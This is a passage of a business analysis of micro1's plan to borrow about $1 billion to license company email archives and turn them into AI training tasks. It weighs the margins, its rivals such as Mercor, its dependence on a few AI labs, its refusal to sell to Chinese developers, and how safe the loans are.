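A lab might also pay extra to be the only customer. If it paid $3 million for exclusive use, micro1 would earn a 67% margin from one sale without having to find other buyers. The lab would have something its rivals don't only if the lift company's licence to micro1 is exclusive too. Otherwise a competitor could license the same records and build its own version.

At this example's prices, $1 billion would buy 2,000 archives. Turning them into tasks would cost another $1 billion, which the loans may not cover. A year's interest would add $120 million. To recover the $2.12 billion, micro1 would need 1,767 sales at $1.2 million each, slightly less than one per archive. That seems achievable if it chooses its archives well.

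The high margins would be harder to achieve. Selling all 2,000 archives to five labs each would bring in $12 billion. Ekonomim reports that Ansari estimated in late 2025 that large labs were spending $15 billion a year on AI training. He apparently meant data and experts, since computing costs far more. micro1 would have to win 80% of that market with office records alone. Ansari also expected the market to pass $100 billion within two years, which would make $12 billion much less far-fetched, but he stands to benefit from that growth. More likely, a few excellent archives will sell many times and many ordinary ones will sell once or never.

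### Buyers and rivals

Demand has been growing. Mercor, the competitor with the best-documented finances, had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Its run rate reached $2 billion in June, according to Lazarus (2026), *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*. Handshake, which began as a careers network for students, passed a $1 billion run rate earlier in the year. Fleet, which sells copies of popular software such as Salesforce and Excel for agents to practise in, grew from $1 million to more than $60 million in well under a year. Investors were discussing valuing it at about $750 million.

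Labs increasingly want whole simulated workplaces. In July, Mercor, whose experts already wrote tasks and rubrics, bought Deeptune, a start-up that makes the simulated software those tasks run in. Surge also builds environments, such as its computer-parts shop. micro1 therefore has to compete both for good records and for the labs' orders.

Ansari says micro1 doesn't compete on price. Business Today quotes him calling it one of the most expensive suppliers of human data, with quality and speed as its selling points. Charging high prices works better for expert work than for company records, because a lab can't easily get the same doctor's judgement elsewhere. If the lift company signs a non-exclusive licence, Mercor can buy the same emails and charge less for the result.

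The rivals also share the same few customers. Makers of AI models accounted for about 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the largest. micro1 hasn't published a similar figure. *micro1*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, describes the company's revenue as heavily concentrated among a limited number of well-funded labs, which is very plausible because micro1 sells the same kind of work as Mercor. Outside China, perhaps ten labs could pay $1.2 million for one archive, so selling each archive to five of them would mean winning half the market every time.

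Those customers can also do without a supplier like micro1. Google went directly to Spirit for its records, and DeepSeek has AI agents build its environments. A lab that buys directly avoids paying micro1's margin and keeps the material from its competitors. That is well worth the effort for an airline's archive, but less attractive for 2,000 small businesses, each with its own contract, privacy problems and disorganized files, so micro1 has a better chance of keeping that work. Ámbito reports that two AI labs, which it doesn't name, bought shares in micro1, and they seem to expect it to remain useful.

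### The refusal to sell to China

Selling one dataset to many customers has caused an argument about who those customers are. Critics say some American suppliers sell ready-made data to Chinese developers, which helps them catch up with American labs. Inc. Russia reports that Ansari wrote on X in the summer of 2026 that micro1, unlike several competitors, doesn't sell to Chinese model developers. He added that the results of those competitors' sales were already visible in Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

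The critics' argument about money is reasonable. A supplier that has already sold a set of medical questions to three American labs can sell it again at almost no cost, so it can offer a Chinese lab expert work for much less than that lab would pay to commission it. But Kimi K3 is weak evidence, because a good model can come from good data, good methods or both, and Chinese labs also generate training data themselves. Ansari was also criticising his rivals, and American labs may prefer a supplier that stays out of China.

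The law already requires part of this policy. Since April 2025, a US Justice Department rule has barred American companies from selling large amounts of sensitive personal data, such as health or financial details, to Chinese buyers, even in de-identified form. A single lift company's files would rarely contain enough of this data to fall under the rule, but an archive like Spirit's could. A voluntary refusal goes further than the rule, which wouldn't stop a supplier from selling maths problems or invented office tasks.

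Losing one customer probably costs micro1 little on its best archives. In the example, having four customers instead of five lowers the gross margin from 83% to 79%. The loss is larger on an archive that only two labs want, where it cuts the margin from 58% to 17%. micro1 also has to make sure that its customers don't pass the data on. Even if they don't, an American lab could train on the data and release the model for anyone to download, which would give a Chinese developer some of the benefit without seeing the records.

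### How safe the loans look

Citi and Hercules are lending to a profitable company that investors recently valued at about four times the planned debt. Its monthly revenue has grown more than tenfold in under a year. If micro1 sells the first archives several times over, it could repay early and borrow again on better terms. If the lenders lend the money in stages, they can stop after the first $100 million or $200 million and lose far less than $1 billion.

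The main protections could all fail at the same time. Suppose one lab provides 40% of micro1's revenue and decides to build its environments itself. Monthly revenue falls from $86 million to about $52 million. If micro1 keeps 35% of that and its other costs stay the same, it goes from an $11 million profit to a loss of about $1 million, before paying $10 million in interest. The lab's decision would also make the archives harder to sell and reduce the value of the shares. micro1 has survived losing its biggest customer before, but it didn't have $1 billion of debt then.

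Falling data prices would also hurt micro1, though less visibly. If Almeida is right about the early-seller premium, micro1 is buying with borrowed money when prices are highest. A rival that waits a year could license similar records for less, build similar tasks and undercut micro1.

The cost of legal claims is harder to estimate. After hackers stole data from Mercor in March 2026, a class action alleged that the roughly four terabytes they took included passport scans and bank details. Mercor replied that the breach had affected only a very limited part of its sensitive information, Lazarus writes. Foody says every frontier lab has since bought more from the company, so a breach needn't drive customers away. But micro1 will hold the raw emails of hundreds of businesses, many with confidentiality agreements of their own, and one leak could bring claims from the sellers, their staff and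 their customers at once.

Asianet Newsable reports that borrowing has become much harder for small firms that rent out AI chips, and that Elon Musk thinks lenders have nearly stopped lending to those without varied sources of income. micro1 is in a different business and makes a profit, but its income isn't varied either.

Lending the first few hundred million dollars looks reasonable, especially if labs have already ordered what micro1 will build. Lending the whole $1 billion before the first archives have sold would mean relying on the company's growth, with little to seize if that growth stopped. If lenders share this view, micro1's spending will depend on early sales, and a business that applies next summer may find that micro1 doesn't have the money to buy its emails.
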